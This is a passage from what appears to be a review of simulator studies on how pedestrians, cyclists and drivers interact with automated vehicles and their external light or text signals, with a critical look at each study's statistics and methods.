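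They conclude that no single measure is valid everywhere. Time to collision (TTC) and the arrival difference can be calculated during the encounter, so an automated vehicle (AV) can use them to decide whether to brake. Post-encroachment time (PET) is known only afterwards. None of these measures gives the probability of a crash. To estimate that probability, researchers fit a statistical model to the most extreme near misses and extrapolate to the point of collision, which requires data from a great many encounters.

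Measures that can be calculated only for some outcomes can also mislead. Del Re and colleagues had ten people cross the path of a small robot that followed a fixed route like a tram, sometimes with a warning. They calculated post-encroachment time (PET) only for people who crossed in front of the robot. People stopped to let the robot pass in 3% of encounters without a warning and 18% with one, so the PET comparison left out the people whom the warning influenced most.

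### Looking, sweating and answering questions

Eye trackers show whether, when and for how long a pedestrian looked at the AV, but the data are patchy. Xu had usable gaze records for 179 of 235 pedestrian crossings and only 66 of 157 bicycle crossings. The data are also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues treat looking at the AV as a sign of distraction, so they count less of it as an improvement. Xu suggests that pedestrians who looked at the AV for less time may have felt more confident, but they might also have been careless. Colley and colleagues found that people who looked at the AV for longer reported slightly less mental effort, and took this as a sign that the AV was a helpful source of information. The correlation was −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, too little to support much of a conclusion.

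Skin conductance rises when people sweat, which makes it a rough indicator of stress. *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring* (2024) found that stress in a virtual street was higher while people were crossing than while they waited on the pavement, and lower if the road had a central refuge. Participants can't easily fake this response to please the experimenter. But both excitement and fear raise skin conductance, and the response typically lags its trigger by a second or more. In a 3-second crossing, it is difficult to tell whether the pedestrian was reacting to stepping off the kerb or to the approaching automated vehicle.

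Questionnaires are the only direct measure of what people thought. Colley and colleagues measured trust with two statements rated from 1 to 5, perceived safety with four pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed" rated from −3 to +3, and workload with one question about mental demand rated from 1 to 20. When the AV showed its light signal, average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72, perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62, and mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8.

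### Feeling safe and being safe

Participants felt safer with the signal but did not all act on that feeling in the same way. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later, while pedestrians' entry times did not change significantly. Every AV that participants encountered yielded, so they were right to feel safer.

Sun and colleagues' experiment better tests whether such a feeling is justified, because half of its AVs drove on. In those trials, a "DON'T WALK" message that appeared whenever the AV came within 25 metres raised perceived safety from 5.75 to 6.84 out of 10, while participants' rating of their own attention to the surrounding traffic fell from 7.11 to 5.97. Their arrival difference with the other car, driven by a simulated human in the far lane, also shrank. Half of the values were between 2 and 5 seconds without the message, compared with 1.4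 and 3.8 seconds with it. People therefore felt safer while their margin to the car that the message did not concern got smaller. This finding is weakened a little because the arrival differences have no plus or minus sign, so some of the small values may belong to people who stepped out safely behind that car.

Crossing initiation time also fails to separate the watchful pedestrian from the careless one in the earlier example. If both step off at the invented crossing at 4.5 seconds instead of 5, each has a Leeds crossing initiation time of 2.5 seconds and leaves the lane at 7.5 seconds, with a PET of 1.5 seconds. Both results are better than the original pedestrian's. The watchful pedestrian saw the AV begin to brake at 4 seconds, while the careless one barely looked. If the AV hadn't braked, the watchful pedestrian would have stayed on the kerb, and the careless one would have been 3 metres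 into the lane when it arrived.

*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) found that signals on AVs shortened pedestrians' waiting time on a multi-lane street. A shorter wait alone could mean that pedestrians judged sooner that it was safe to cross, or that they relied on the signal without checking the traffic. Trials with non-yielding cars, or at least gaze records, help to distinguish the two.

A slower start is not necessarily worse. At Leeds, pedestrians took slightly longer to step out at zebra crossings, where the law gave them priority, than at unmarked ones. This may be partly because the analysis covers only 836 of the 1,279 recorded encounters, presumably those in which the pedestrian went first. At an unmarked crossing, a pedestrian who hesitates for long usually loses the chance to go first and is left out of the analysis, so the remaining crossings are mostly quick ones.

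### Many trials, few people

Those 1,279 encounters came from only 32 pairs. If a bold pedestrian meets a patient driver 40 times, the result is a lot of quick crossings that reveal much about that pair and rather little about people in general. An ordinary regression would treat them as separate pieces of evidence. A mixed-effects model gives each pair its own baseline:

crossing initiation time = average + effect of time gap + effect of crossing type + this pair's habit + chance

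(The full Leeds model also has terms for age, gender, waiting time and personality.) The effects of time gap and crossing type are fixed, meaning the same for everyone. The pair's habit is a random effect, which the model treats as a draw from a population of possible pairs. At Leeds, habit accounted for 45% of the variation that the fixed effects left over. A standard formula shows what this does to the evidence. With about 26 crossings per pair, the 836 crossings are worth

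836 ÷ (1 + 25 × 0.45) ≈ 68

independent ones for estimating an overall average. Repetition is far more useful for comparing zebra and unmarked crossings, because each pair experienced both and serves as its own comparison.

The Leeds model allows each pair a different baseline but assumes that all pairs respond equally to a longer gap. If some pairs respond much more strongly than others, the model will understate the uncertainty in the average effect. It also can't separate the pedestrian's habits from the driver's, since each pedestrian met only one driver. Xu's model has one random effect for the pair and another for each person within it.

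Sun and colleagues used tests designed for separate groups of people, although the same 32 participants went through every condition. Such tests are usually too cautious in this situation, because they ignore that a slow person tends to be slow throughout. The differences Sun and colleagues found would therefore probably hold up in a better analysis, but their failure to find others is weaker evidence that none exist. Del Re and colleagues averaged each person's crossings before comparing them. The mean PET was 3.41 seconds with a warning and 2.97 without, but with ten people the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). It is therefore unclear whether the warnings added about half a second or had no effect.

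The same caution applies to statistical interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Colley and colleagues found no significant interaction between the signal and the participant's role in ratings of trust, perceived safety and workload, and they conclude that one signal design can serve pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. But a non-significant interaction doesn't show that the signal affects every role in the same way.

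Suppose each person's gain in perceived safety from the signal differs between walking and cycling, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across people. A study with 40 participants would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.7 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The signal's whole effect was 0.98 points, so cyclists could benefit much less than pedestrians and the experiment might not detect it. To show that the design works equally well for both, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, and then show that the plausible range of differences lies entirely below it.

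In the same data, the effect of the AV's signal on how soon people first looked at the AV did differ significantly between pedestrians, cyclists and drivers.

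## Who goes first when a live driver meets a live pedestrian?

Before an automated vehicle (AV) can replace a human driver, its designers need to know how drivers behave at crossings. Unlike a programmed car, a live driver adapts to the pedestrian as the pedestrian adapts to the driver, so putting both people in the same virtual street shows when drivers brake, how hard, and what they do if the pedestrian hesitates. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* that an AV that moves in familiar ways should be easier to understand and less prone to standoffs.

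Much of this evidence comes from the University of Leeds. *Vehicle pedestrian interaction* (Sadraei, Romano and colleagues, 2020) introduced a linked simulator there that could put either a human-driven or an automated car in front of a live pedestrian. The later experiment by Kalantari and colleagues shows most fully how a driver and a pedestrian behave when neither is scripted.

### The Leeds pairs

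The study paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians, with eight pairs for each combination of men and women in the two roles. The drivers were aged 21 to 50 and the pedestrians 19 to 34. Both knew the other was a real person, but they waited in separate rooms and never met. The driver sat in a Jaguar cab on a moving platform, inside a dome showing the street, while the pedestrian walked in the CAVE. About half of the 1,279 recorded encounters took place at a zebra crossing, and the time gaps ranged from 3 to 7 seconds.

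The driver saw the pedestrian as 14 pink spheres, one for each marker on the person's body, which showed posture and movement but no face. The pedestrian saw a car with nobody at the wheel, so they could not see the driver nod or wave.

At the zebra, every pedestrian went first when the time gap was 5 seconds or more. At the unmarked crossing, pedestrians went first less often at every gap, and only a little over 80% of the time even at 7 seconds. Walking across the lane takes about 3 seconds, so in nearly a fifth of encounters with a 7-second gap, the pedestrian let the driver go first despite having more than enough time to cross. Kalantari, Lin and colleagues later found broadly similar behaviour in 562 encounters on streets in the same city (*Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, 2025).

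In the encounters that the timing analysis covers, drivers lost about 0.9 seconds more at a zebra than at an unmarked crossing, and about one second less for each extra second of time gap. Pedestrians took 0.3 seconds longer to walk across a zebra than an unmarked crossing, perhaps because they felt less need to hurry.

### What a zebra is worth in seconds

Kalantari and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which predicts the odds that the pedestrian goes first. The odds are the probability of going first divided by the probability of not doing so, and the model adds up effects on their logarithm:

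log-odds = baseline + 1.855 × time gap in seconds − 5.077 if there is no zebra + smaller terms

Each extra second in the time gap multiplies the odds that the pedestrian goes first by about 6.4 (e to the power of 1.855). If the pedestrian and driver are equally likely to go first at some gap, one more second would raise the pedestrian's chance to 86%, and one second less would lower it to 14%. Removing the zebra divides the odds by about 160, so a pedestrian who goes first 99% of the time at a zebra would do so only 38% of the time at the same gap without one.

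Dividing 5.077 by 1.855 gives 2.7, so removing the zebra has the same effect as shortening the time gap by 2.7 seconds. A car 7 seconds away from an unmarked crossing therefore discourages pedestrians about as much as a car 4.3 seconds away from a zebra. Yang and colleagues analysed the same encounters using a model with fewer personal details, and their figures imply that the zebra is equivalent to 3.0 seconds of extra time gap.

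Either figure is only an average. The model assumes that a zebra is equivalent to the same number of seconds at every gap. The data cannot really confirm this, because only the encounters at 3 and 4 seconds show how much the gap matters at a zebra. The experiment does establish that the marking itself changed the outcome, since Kalantari and colleagues varied it at random on an otherwise similar road.

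### Personality, waiting and speed

After the encounters, participants filled in two personality questionnaires. One measured sensation seeking, the appetite for intense and novel experiences. The other measured social value orientation, or how much someone cares about another person's gain, by asking participants to divide money between themselves and a fictional partner. Kalantari and colleagues used the difference between the two people's scores in each pair, reasoning that a driver's consideration for others matters more when the pedestrian is pushy.

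Dividing each effect by 1.855 shows how small these differences are next to the zebra.

| Change | Effect on log-odds | Equivalent change in time gap |
|---|---|---|
| No zebra | −5.08 | −2.7 s |
| Pair one standard deviation more inclined to let the pedestrian go first | +1.57 | +0.8 s |
| Pedestrian 10 points above the driver on sensation seeking | −0.79 | −0.4 s |
| 10 seconds longer since the pedestrian's last crossing | −0.52 | −0.3 s |
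| Pedestrian 10 degrees above the driver on social value orientation | +0.07 (not significant) | under +0.1 s |

The second row comes from the baseline that the model gives each pair. These baselines account for 43% of the variation that the other terms leave unexplained, so pairs differed, but the questionnaires explained little of the difference. The sample contained nobody whom the money test classes as an individualist or competitor, which may be part of the reason. The experiment therefore could not show how a truly selfish driver behaves.

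Pedestrians who scored higher than their driver on sensation seeking went first less often, which is also the opposite of what one would expect. Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the drivers' speed explains this. At the same time gap, a faster car is farther away, and people judge partly by distance, so they tend to accept a shorter time gap in front of it.

That explanation is shaky. In the results, cars seem to have been faster in the pairs where the pedestrian had the higher score, but the discussion attributes the faster driving to the other pairs. When Kalantari and colleagues added the car's speed one second after the tone to the model, it had no significant effect. The study tested several traits with only 32 pairs, so the sensation-seeking result may be due to chance. Kalantari (2023) published the measurements in *Data for Who goes first?*, so others can investigate.

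At Leeds, pedestrians who had waited longer were less likely to go first, whereas research on real streets usually finds that people grow impatient and accept shorter gaps the longer they stand at the kerb. The Leeds study measured waiting from the moment pedestrians set off in the previous encounter, and they spent most of that time behind a bus stop with no view of the nearest lane. They weren't watching unsuitable gaps go by, so they had less reason to become frustrated.

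The experimenters did not set the length of the wait either. It depended partly on how quickly the driver went round the road, and a slower driver would produce both longer waits and shorter distances at the same time gap. Some of the waiting effect may therefore be another effect of speed, and it is weak evidence of how patient people are after standing at a busy kerb for a minute.

### What drivers did with the brake

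Drivers rarely compromised. In encounters with a short time gap, Yang and colleagues found two clusters of average deceleration, with very little in between.

| Time gap | Drivers who kept going | Drivers who yielded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.05 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| 4 s | 0.17 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 5 s | 0.16 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |

Drivers either braked firmly or barely touched the brake. At 6 and 7 seconds the firm braking disappeared, because most drivers had no need to slow down much before the pedestrian set off. Drivers braked harder on average at a zebra crossing (0.68 m/s²) than without one (0.18 m/s²).

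Drivers who went first moved away from the pedestrian, shifting towards the centre of the road by an average of 24 centimetres when the pedestrian stayed on the kerb and 15 centimetres when the pedestrian crossed. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers carry over a habit from walking, in which the person who gives way passes behind the other. A simpler explanation is that drivers who intend to pass leave room for safety.

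Pedestrians probably made little use of this. A 9-centimetre shift seen from 30 metres away looks about a third as wide as the full moon. In Yang and colleagues' fitted model, it would change the odds of crossing by roughly a tenth, whereas an extra 1 m/s² of braking multiplies them by more than twenty.

Yang and colleagues' model implies that, at a time gap of 3 seconds, a zebra crossing multiplies the pedestrian's odds of going first by about ten, even if the driver brakes in the same way. This undercuts their conclusion that motion cues matter more than the zebra, which they drew because the zebra's effect stopped being significant once they added the driver's behaviour to the model. The model lets the zebra's effect vary with the time gap, so the non-significant figure appears to be the effect at a gap of zero, which never occurred. Drivers' braking probably accounts for part of the zebra's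 influence, and pedestrians' confidence in their priority for much of the rest.

The claim that early braking encourages people to cross is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues measured how far away the car was when it braked hardest. That distance grew by about 14 metres for each extra second of time gap, but a car at 30 mph already starts about 13 metres farther away for each extra second. The hardest braking seems to have come roughly two seconds after the tone at every gap, so "early" braking mostly meant that the car had started farther away.

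Another problem is that the braking record ended at different points depending on who went first. It stopped when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb or, if they stayed, once the car had passed. Cars that went first therefore had more opportunity to brake close to the crossing, which would produce some of the difference even if pedestrians ignored when a car braked.

One group of pedestrians set off when the car was about 70 metres away and slowing by just 0.18 m/s², which takes less than 1 mph off its speed over two seconds. They probably crossed because the car was far away, not because they noticed it slowing.

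Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a driver may brake because the pedestrian has moved towards the road, so braking can be a result of the pedestrian's behaviour as well as an influence on it. The experiment controlled the time gap and the zebra crossing but not the braking, so it provides much stronger evidence about the effects of the first two.

Repetition may have changed people's behaviour slightly. With the driver's behaviour held constant, pedestrians became more willing to cross at gaps of 3 and 4 seconds, while drivers moved a little farther from the kerb. Yang and colleagues interpret this as both sides learning how to "win". But the simpler model, which left out the driver's behaviour, showed no overall change in who went first, so any learning made little difference to the outcome.

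### A person or a program at the wheel

Two studies put human-driven and programmed cars into the same scene. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the cars moved differently.

Kearney, Plumert and colleagues at the University of Iowa linked a driving simulator with pedestrians in headsets (*Learning About Driver and Pedestrian Behaviors Through Connected Simulation Technology*, 2020). Each pedestrian met a line of three cars, with the live driver's car between two programmed ones. The pedestrians had to cross back and forth as many times as possible without being hit, at a junction or at a marked mid-block crossing. Twenty-seven adults took part.

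Pedestrians were more likely to cross in front of the live driver than in front of programmed cars. All 13 collisions in the 162 crossings involved programmed cars, and most happened in the middle of the block. Kearney and colleagues conclude that people behave differently with each other than with simulated road users, even without knowing it. Only 43% of the pedestrians said they could tell which driver was real.

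The experiment cannot really isolate the effect of a human driver, because the researchers programmed the other cars to often not yield. In the middle of the block, these cars slowed for only about half of the crossings, while the live drivers typically slowed. Pedestrians may simply have responded sensibly to cars that gave way more often. The live car also always came second in line, so any effect of its human driver is mixed up with the effect of its position. After crossing in front of a live driver who yielded, a pedestrian who wanted to fit in one more crossing faced a programmed car that might not stop.

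The drivers' results raise a similar problem. Live drivers slowed for longer when the pedestrian was live than when it was computer-controlled, although only 38% of them said they could tell the difference. But the two kinds of pedestrian behaved differently. The simulated ones set off when the driver reached a trigger point, while the live ones chose their own moment and were trying to cross as often as they could. Repeated crossings could keep a car slow for longer, whether or not the driver sensed a real person.

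In Leeds, Lyu, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the human-driven and computer-controlled cars much more alike in *A distributed simulation study to investigate pedestrians' road-crossing decisions and head movements*. Each of 25 pairs of people completed 32 trials on a one-way, single-lane road without markings. The pedestrian could cross in the gap between two cars, and the second car always approached at 30 mph under computer control. In half the trials, the driver took over 60 metres from the pedestrian, with an instruction either to yield or to keep going. In the other half, the car stayed under computer control.

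When the programmed car yielded, it began to brake at 40 metres, either gently (2.5 m/s², stopping 4 metres away) or firmly (3.2 m/s², stopping 12 metres away). Pedestrians knew that only some cars had a human driver, but not which ones.

| Second car | Crossed in front of it | Average wait before setting off | Car's average distance then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, yielding | 92% | 4.3 s | 41 m |
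| Program, gentle braking | 92% | 6.7 s | 21 m |
| Program, firm braking | 92% | 5.6 s | 27 m |
| Human, told to keep going | 27.5% | 1.1 s | 70 m |
| Program, not braking | 19% | 0.6 s | 70 m |

The wait is the time from when the first car had passed until the pedestrian stepped off the kerb.

The three identical figures for yielding cars are weaker evidence than they seem. Lyu and colleagues had to discard 25 of the 32 other trials in those rows, mostly because the person had crossed too early, in front of the first car. People crossed in 98% of the usable trials with a yielding car, which left no room for a preference between human and programmed cars to show up.

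The waiting times are more informative. People set off sooner in front of the human drivers, most of whom started braking as soon as they took over at 60 metres, whereas the programmed car started braking at 40 metres. When people stepped out, all three cars were doing about 9 mph on average, but the human-driven one was much farther away. The earlier a car made room, the sooner people set off, so special trust in human drivers probably explains little of the difference.

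Pedestrians may have crossed more often in front of non-yielding cars that had a human driver. They crossed in front of 27.5% of those cars and 19% of the non-yielding cars without one. Lyu and colleagues treat the two rates as similar, but Kalantari and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, write that pedestrians crossed less in front of the AV. The gap would be barely statistically significant if all trials were independent, but they were not, because they came from the same 25 people.

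This may be because Lyu and colleagues allowed drivers to brake if they felt uncomfortable driving on when somebody stepped out. When pedestrians set off, the human-driven cars were averaging 26.8 mph, with considerable variation, while the programmed cars were travelling at an almost constant 29.6 mph. Some drivers had apparently slowed down despite the instruction.

Most people who crossed in front of a car that did not yield started within about a second of the first car passing. The second car was then about 5 seconds away, enough time to cross a 4.2-metre lane. They were using a gap and did not need the car to give way, so it hardly mattered whether the car had a driver.

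Pedestrians turned their heads more in the last two seconds before stepping out, whoever was driving, so an AV could use this as an early sign that someone is about to cross. While crossing, they turned their heads less often in front of the gently braking programmed car than in front of the other two yielding cars. They had waited longest for that car, and it had usually almost stopped by the time they stepped out.

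In interviews afterwards, pedestrians said they could not tell the two kinds of car apart by how they yielded.

### Taking the driver away

These findings about pedestrians should largely apply to AVs. In the main Leeds experiment, pedestrians responded to the time gap and braking of a car with no visible driver, which is roughly what they would encounter with an AV. Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that a given movement has much the same effect whether a person or a program produces it.

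Lyu and colleagues never told pedestrians which car was automated, so their experiment tests how people respond to a car's movement and not to the knowledge that nobody is driving. Someone who recognises a robotaxi may expect it to be more cautious than a human driver, or less reliable. A direct test would replay one recorded approach to two groups of pedestrians and tell only one group that the car was automated. Any difference in crossing would then come from what people believed about the car.

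The percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they depend partly on how drivers behaved. A zebra was worth 2.7 seconds partly because drivers braked harder there and pedestrians could count on it. If an AV gave way to everyone, at marked and unmarked crossings alike, pedestrians who had learned this would have much less reason to treat the two differently. If it yielded only where the law required, the zebra might matter more than it does with human drivers, who sometimes let people cross elsewhere out of courtesy.

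The drivers' all-or-nothing braking seems a good model for an AV, since pedestrians have less to interpret when a car clearly either stops or keeps going. We can't tell from the Leeds data whether pedestrians cope better with this style, though, because drivers so rarely did anything in between. Drivers also often braked firmly because the experimenters had set a short gap. An AV that detected the pedestrian sooner could slow earlier and more gently, and would probably be just as clear.

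AVs would also change what people learn from repeated encounters. A Leeds pedestrian who met the same driver 40 times learned about that driver, which would be little use with the next one. Cars running the same software behave alike, so a pedestrian who finds out that one of them always stops has learned something about all of them.

Finally, the experimenters gave the drivers in Leeds a reason to go first by asking them to imagine they were late for a meeting. How strongly an AV presses for priority depends instead on how its designers weigh a few seconds of delay against the risk of frightening or hitting someone, and experiments with human drivers cannot determine what that balance should be.

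## Do signals on automated vehicles help pedestrians decide when to cross?

Drivers in the Leeds experiment mostly braked either firmly or barely at all, and pedestrians can easily tell the two apart once the braking has taken effect. This is harder in the first second because, as the TransCAVE-E approach showed, a car that has just begun to brake is barely behind where it would have been without braking. An AV travelling at 30 mph that starts to brake 33 metres from a pedestrian must slow at 3 m/s² to stop 3 metres short. From the kerb, it looks only about 1% narrower after half a second than if it had kept its speed, and about 7% narrower after a full second. The pedestrian also can't see its brake lights, which are at the back.

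An external signal can come on as soon as the AV's software has decided to yield, so the pedestrian doesn't have to wait until the vehicle's movement makes this clear. But a pedestrian who sets off that early is relying only on the signal, and would step out even if it were wrong.

### Faster and more confident crossings

In Sun and colleagues' Shanghai study, some yielding AVs displayed "WALK" on the roof or window once they were within 25 metres. The display cut pedestrians' average time between first looking at the AV and setting off from 6.9 to 5.4 seconds. Participants' ratings of how early they recognised the AV's intention rose from 5.1 to 6.6 out of 10, and perceived safety rose from 6.4 to 7.5. Colley and colleagues tested one light signal with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and also found higher trust and perceived safety.

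A favourable result doesn't always show that the signal was responsible. In *Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians*, Zhanguzhinova, Makó and colleagues (2023) tested 51 people aged 15 to 70 in Győr, Hungary, at a virtual copy of a real zebra crossing. A light on the AV's front bumper turned from red to green when the AV stopped. Participants moved their right leg when they would have crossed, and in the slower of the two scenes where the AV yielded, 80% did so while the light was green. Afterwards, 18% said they would cross on the green light without hesitating, and 75% said they would rely on it after some practice.

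But the light turned green only when the AV had already stopped, and no scene showed the same AV without a light. People might have crossed just as promptly in front of a stationary car with no signal. The experiment shows that people understood and liked the light, but not that it helped them decide when to cross.

Designers also have to choose whether a signal describes the vehicle ("Braking") or advises the pedestrian ("Walk"). Pedestrians can understand written advice without learning it first, according to research that Zhanguzhinova and colleagues review, but the words have to be translated. Lights need no translation but can be hard to understand. In one simulator experiment in the same review, roughly a quarter of the participants had no idea what the AV's light meant.

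### When the light is wrong

Most experiments with signals cannot show whether people rely on them too much, because the signals are always right. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the Leeds CAVE by letting people get used to a reliable signal and then making it fail.

Sixty participants each faced 50 approaches by an automated vehicle travelling at 30 mph on a single lane 4.19 metres wide. A pulsing white band of light around the car came on in three-quarters of the approaches in which it yielded, and never when it drove on. The light came on one second before the car began to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the other half. The consent form explained that a lit band meant the car was yielding.

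At first, both groups stepped into the road earlier when the light came on than when the car braked in the same way without it, and they reported more trust and less risk. The group with the early light started crossing sooner than the group with the late one.

On the 37th approach, the light came on but the car kept going at 30 mph. Each participant had seen the light 18 times in the main trials, and the car had yielded every time. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Only four had been on the road when the car passed in any of the 12 earlier approaches with no light and no braking.

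The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, so the car arrived 2.8 seconds later. According to the position records, people who changed their minds began to step back just under two seconds after the light came on, when the car was about a second away. The car was 1.9 metres wide and would have missed anyone within about a metre of the kerb, but some participants had gone farther than that.

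Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to cause more of these errors, because it trained people to move before the car braked. But the rates were similar, with 10 of 28 people on the road in the early group and 9 of 25 in the late group. Having seen the light come on only after braking had begun therefore didn't protect people when it later came on without any braking.

Trust fell to around 2 out of 10 after the failure and largely recovered once the light was reliable again. When the light failed a second time, 13 approaches later, nobody in the early group was on the road, but five people in the late group (20%) were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early group had learned to wait briefly and check that the car was slowing, whereas the late group had too little time to do both. The design of the failure may also have contributed, because the light failed at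 38 metres for everyone, but the late group had only seen it come on at about 21 or 31 metres. The car may therefore have seemed to leave them more room than usual.

The 36% can't be taken as an estimate of what would happen on a street, because the researchers had told participants what the light meant, the simulator had no sound, and nobody could get hurt. The analysis also leaves out seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding. The researchers considered this behavior unrealistic, and report that including these people made little difference. The comparison with approaches that had no light is more convincing, because the same people in the same laboratory rarely stepped in front of a moving car until a light came on.

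The failure doesn't require a broken AV either. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that an AV might turn on its light for somebody farther down the road. The signal would then be accurate, but a pedestrian who assumed that it was meant for them would be in the same danger. (How several pedestrians at one crossing read a signal is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

### A signal in one lane and a car in the next

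On wider roads, pedestrians can also misread an accurate signal. An AV that displays "Walk" may be yielding in its own lane, but a car in the next lane may not yield.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed a virtual street in front of two lanes of AVs travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the AVs in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The AVs in each lane showed no signal, a description of what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). Participants saw each of the nine combinations twice, once with each lane yielding. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

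The experiment mentioned earlier found shorter waits only when one lane had signals. In the table, the margin is the PET in the near lane, and the ranges cover the different wordings.

| Signals on the AVs in | Average wait before crossing | Average margin in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| neither lane | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| near lane only | 7.6 to 8.9 s | 1.7 to 1.8 s |
| far lane only | 9.1 to 9.5 s | 2.0 s |
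| both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s | 1.2 to 1.9 s |

Pedestrians waited longest when there were signals in both lanes, but still crossed with a smaller safety margin than when there were no signals. They probably spent the extra time working out which message applied to them rather than looking for a safer gap. Those who waited less because of a signal in one lane also crossed with a smaller safety margin.

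The signals also drew pedestrians' gaze. When only the AVs in the far lane had signals, the share of looking time spent on those AVs before crossing rose from 17% to 27% with "Walk" and "Stop", and to 34% with "Braking" and "Driving". Pedestrians need to look at the far lane at some point, but they reach the near lane first.

The researchers counted people as misled if they looked at the non-yielding cars and waited for less than a set minimum, which came from comparable trials in which the yielding cars had no signal. The highest rate of misled people was 53% (24 of 45), when the near-lane AVs drove on without a signal and the far-lane AVs yielded and displayed "Walk". The rate was 11% when the far-lane AVs displayed "Braking" instead.

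This supports describing what the vehicle is doing instead of instructing the pedestrian, since "Braking" implies nothing about the other lane. But participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying, and in some combinations the wording had the opposite effect. When the near-lane AVs yielded and the far-lane AVs also had signals, "Braking" on the near-lane AVs misled about 30% of people, while "Walk" misled only 4%. A "Stop" or "Driving" message in the far lane may have warned people who had seen "Walk" in the near lane, but that would not explain why it failed to warn those who had seen "Braking".

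The word "misled" is also stronger than the method can support. Someone who glances at the traffic, sees a usable gap and goes may fall below both thresholds without having misunderstood anything. People counted as misled by the far lane had about five times the odds of a margin under 1.5 seconds in the near lane, but anyone who sets off quickly in moving traffic tends to leave less room, whatever their reason. The narrower average margins are better evidence because they don't depend on guessing what people were thinking.

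### Signals for negotiating and for refusing

The signals so far show whether an AV will yield. Some AVs may instead decide based on what the pedestrian does, and their signals could show that negotiation is possible.

Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2023) at Clemson University in South Carolina had 50 people cross a four-lane road between junctions to collect food from a restaurant (*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings*). The road had no marked crossing, so pedestrians had no priority. The AVs travelled at 20 mph, with a gap of 4.5 seconds in the near half of the road. The road had either no central strip, a turning lane in the middle or a raised island.

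When a pedestrian stood at the kerb facing the road, the approaching AV turned on a yellow light to show that it was ready to negotiate. If the pedestrian stayed put or hesitated near the kerb, the AV drove on at the same speed. If the pedestrian walked into the AV's path, it braked. The light turned red if the AV no longer had room to stop. In a second version, the AVs behaved the same way but had no lights. A third version added groups of AVs that had blue lights and never stopped.

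The yellow light cut the average wait by 1.8 seconds at the kerb and 1.6 seconds in the middle of the road, compared with the same AVs without lights. Walking time did not change. Because the AVs behaved identically, this comparison isolates the effect of the light well. The reduction at the kerb is considerable, given that people waited there for about 6 seconds on average across all versions.

The yellow light effectively means that the AV will stop if a pedestrian steps out, and Zou and colleagues made sure that every participant understood this before starting. Knowing this gives people a reason to push in front, the behaviour behind the Freezing Robot Problem. Pedestrians also have to enter the road before they know that the AV will stop. The experiment included no AV that displayed yellow and then failed to brake, so it could not show how many people would have stepped out in front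 of one.

When blue AVs were added, people waited 2.1 seconds longer at the kerb than with yellow lights alone, and about as long as with no lights. The longer wait doesn't show that the blue light was a poor signal, because blue AVs never stopped. Waiting for them was the right response, and people had fewer chances to cross whether or not they understood the colour. To measure the effect of the blue light itself, the researchers would have needed to test the same groups of non-stopping AVs without lights.

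### Showing the signal only when it is needed

Because signals may distract people, Sun and colleagues used the TransCAVE-E platform to test an adaptive signal meant to come on only when the pedestrian and the AV seemed to be in conflict over who should go first.

The program first calculates how hard the pedestrian would have to accelerate to reach the conflict point at the same moment as the AV:

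required acceleration = 2 × (d − v × T) ÷ T²

Here d is the pedestrian's distance from the conflict point, v is their walking speed and T is the time the AV needs to get there. Suppose the pedestrian is 2 metres away and walking at 1.2 m/s, and the AV needs 4 seconds. The result is −0.35 m/s². The pedestrian would have to slow down to arrive at the same time as the AV, so they will probably go first. If the pedestrian is walking at 0.4 m/s from the same distance and the AV needs 1.5 seconds, the result is +1.2 m/s². They would have to speed up sharply, so they will probably wait. The program makes the same calculation with the roles reversed.

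Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to find the point where "probably go" turns into "probably wait". They used drone footage of 275 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at junctions without traffic lights. The classifier matched what people did in about 95% of the sampled moments. The vehicles in the footage had human drivers, so the classifier treats an automated vehicle's movement as if a person were driving.

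The program then gives each side a value between 0 (clearly waiting) and 1 (clearly going) and combines the two into a cooperation score, which it updates ten times a second:

score = AV × (1 − pedestrian) + pedestrian × (1 − AV)

If the pedestrian's value is 0.95 and the AV's is 0.05, the score is about 0.9 because the pedestrian and the AV agree that the pedestrian goes first. If both values are 0.95, or both are 0.05, the score is about 0.1. The signal comes on when the two intentions conflict and the score is below 0.9.

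Taken literally, the 0.9 threshold has no effect. Intentions conflict when both values are above 0.5 or both are below it, and the score is then always below 0.5. The threshold would matter only if the signal also came on in uncertain cases of agreement, such as values of 0.7 and 0.3, which give 0.58. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which rule the software used, because the rule determines how often pedestrians see a signal.

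Thirty-two people crossed in front of yielding and non-yielding AVs with no signal, the fixed signal and the adaptive signal, in random order.

| | No signal | Fixed signal | Adaptive signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AV yields** | | | |
| First look until pedestrian or AV has cleared the conflict area | 10.1 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Time spent looking at the AV | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Own rating of attention to other traffic (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
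| **AV drives on** | | | |
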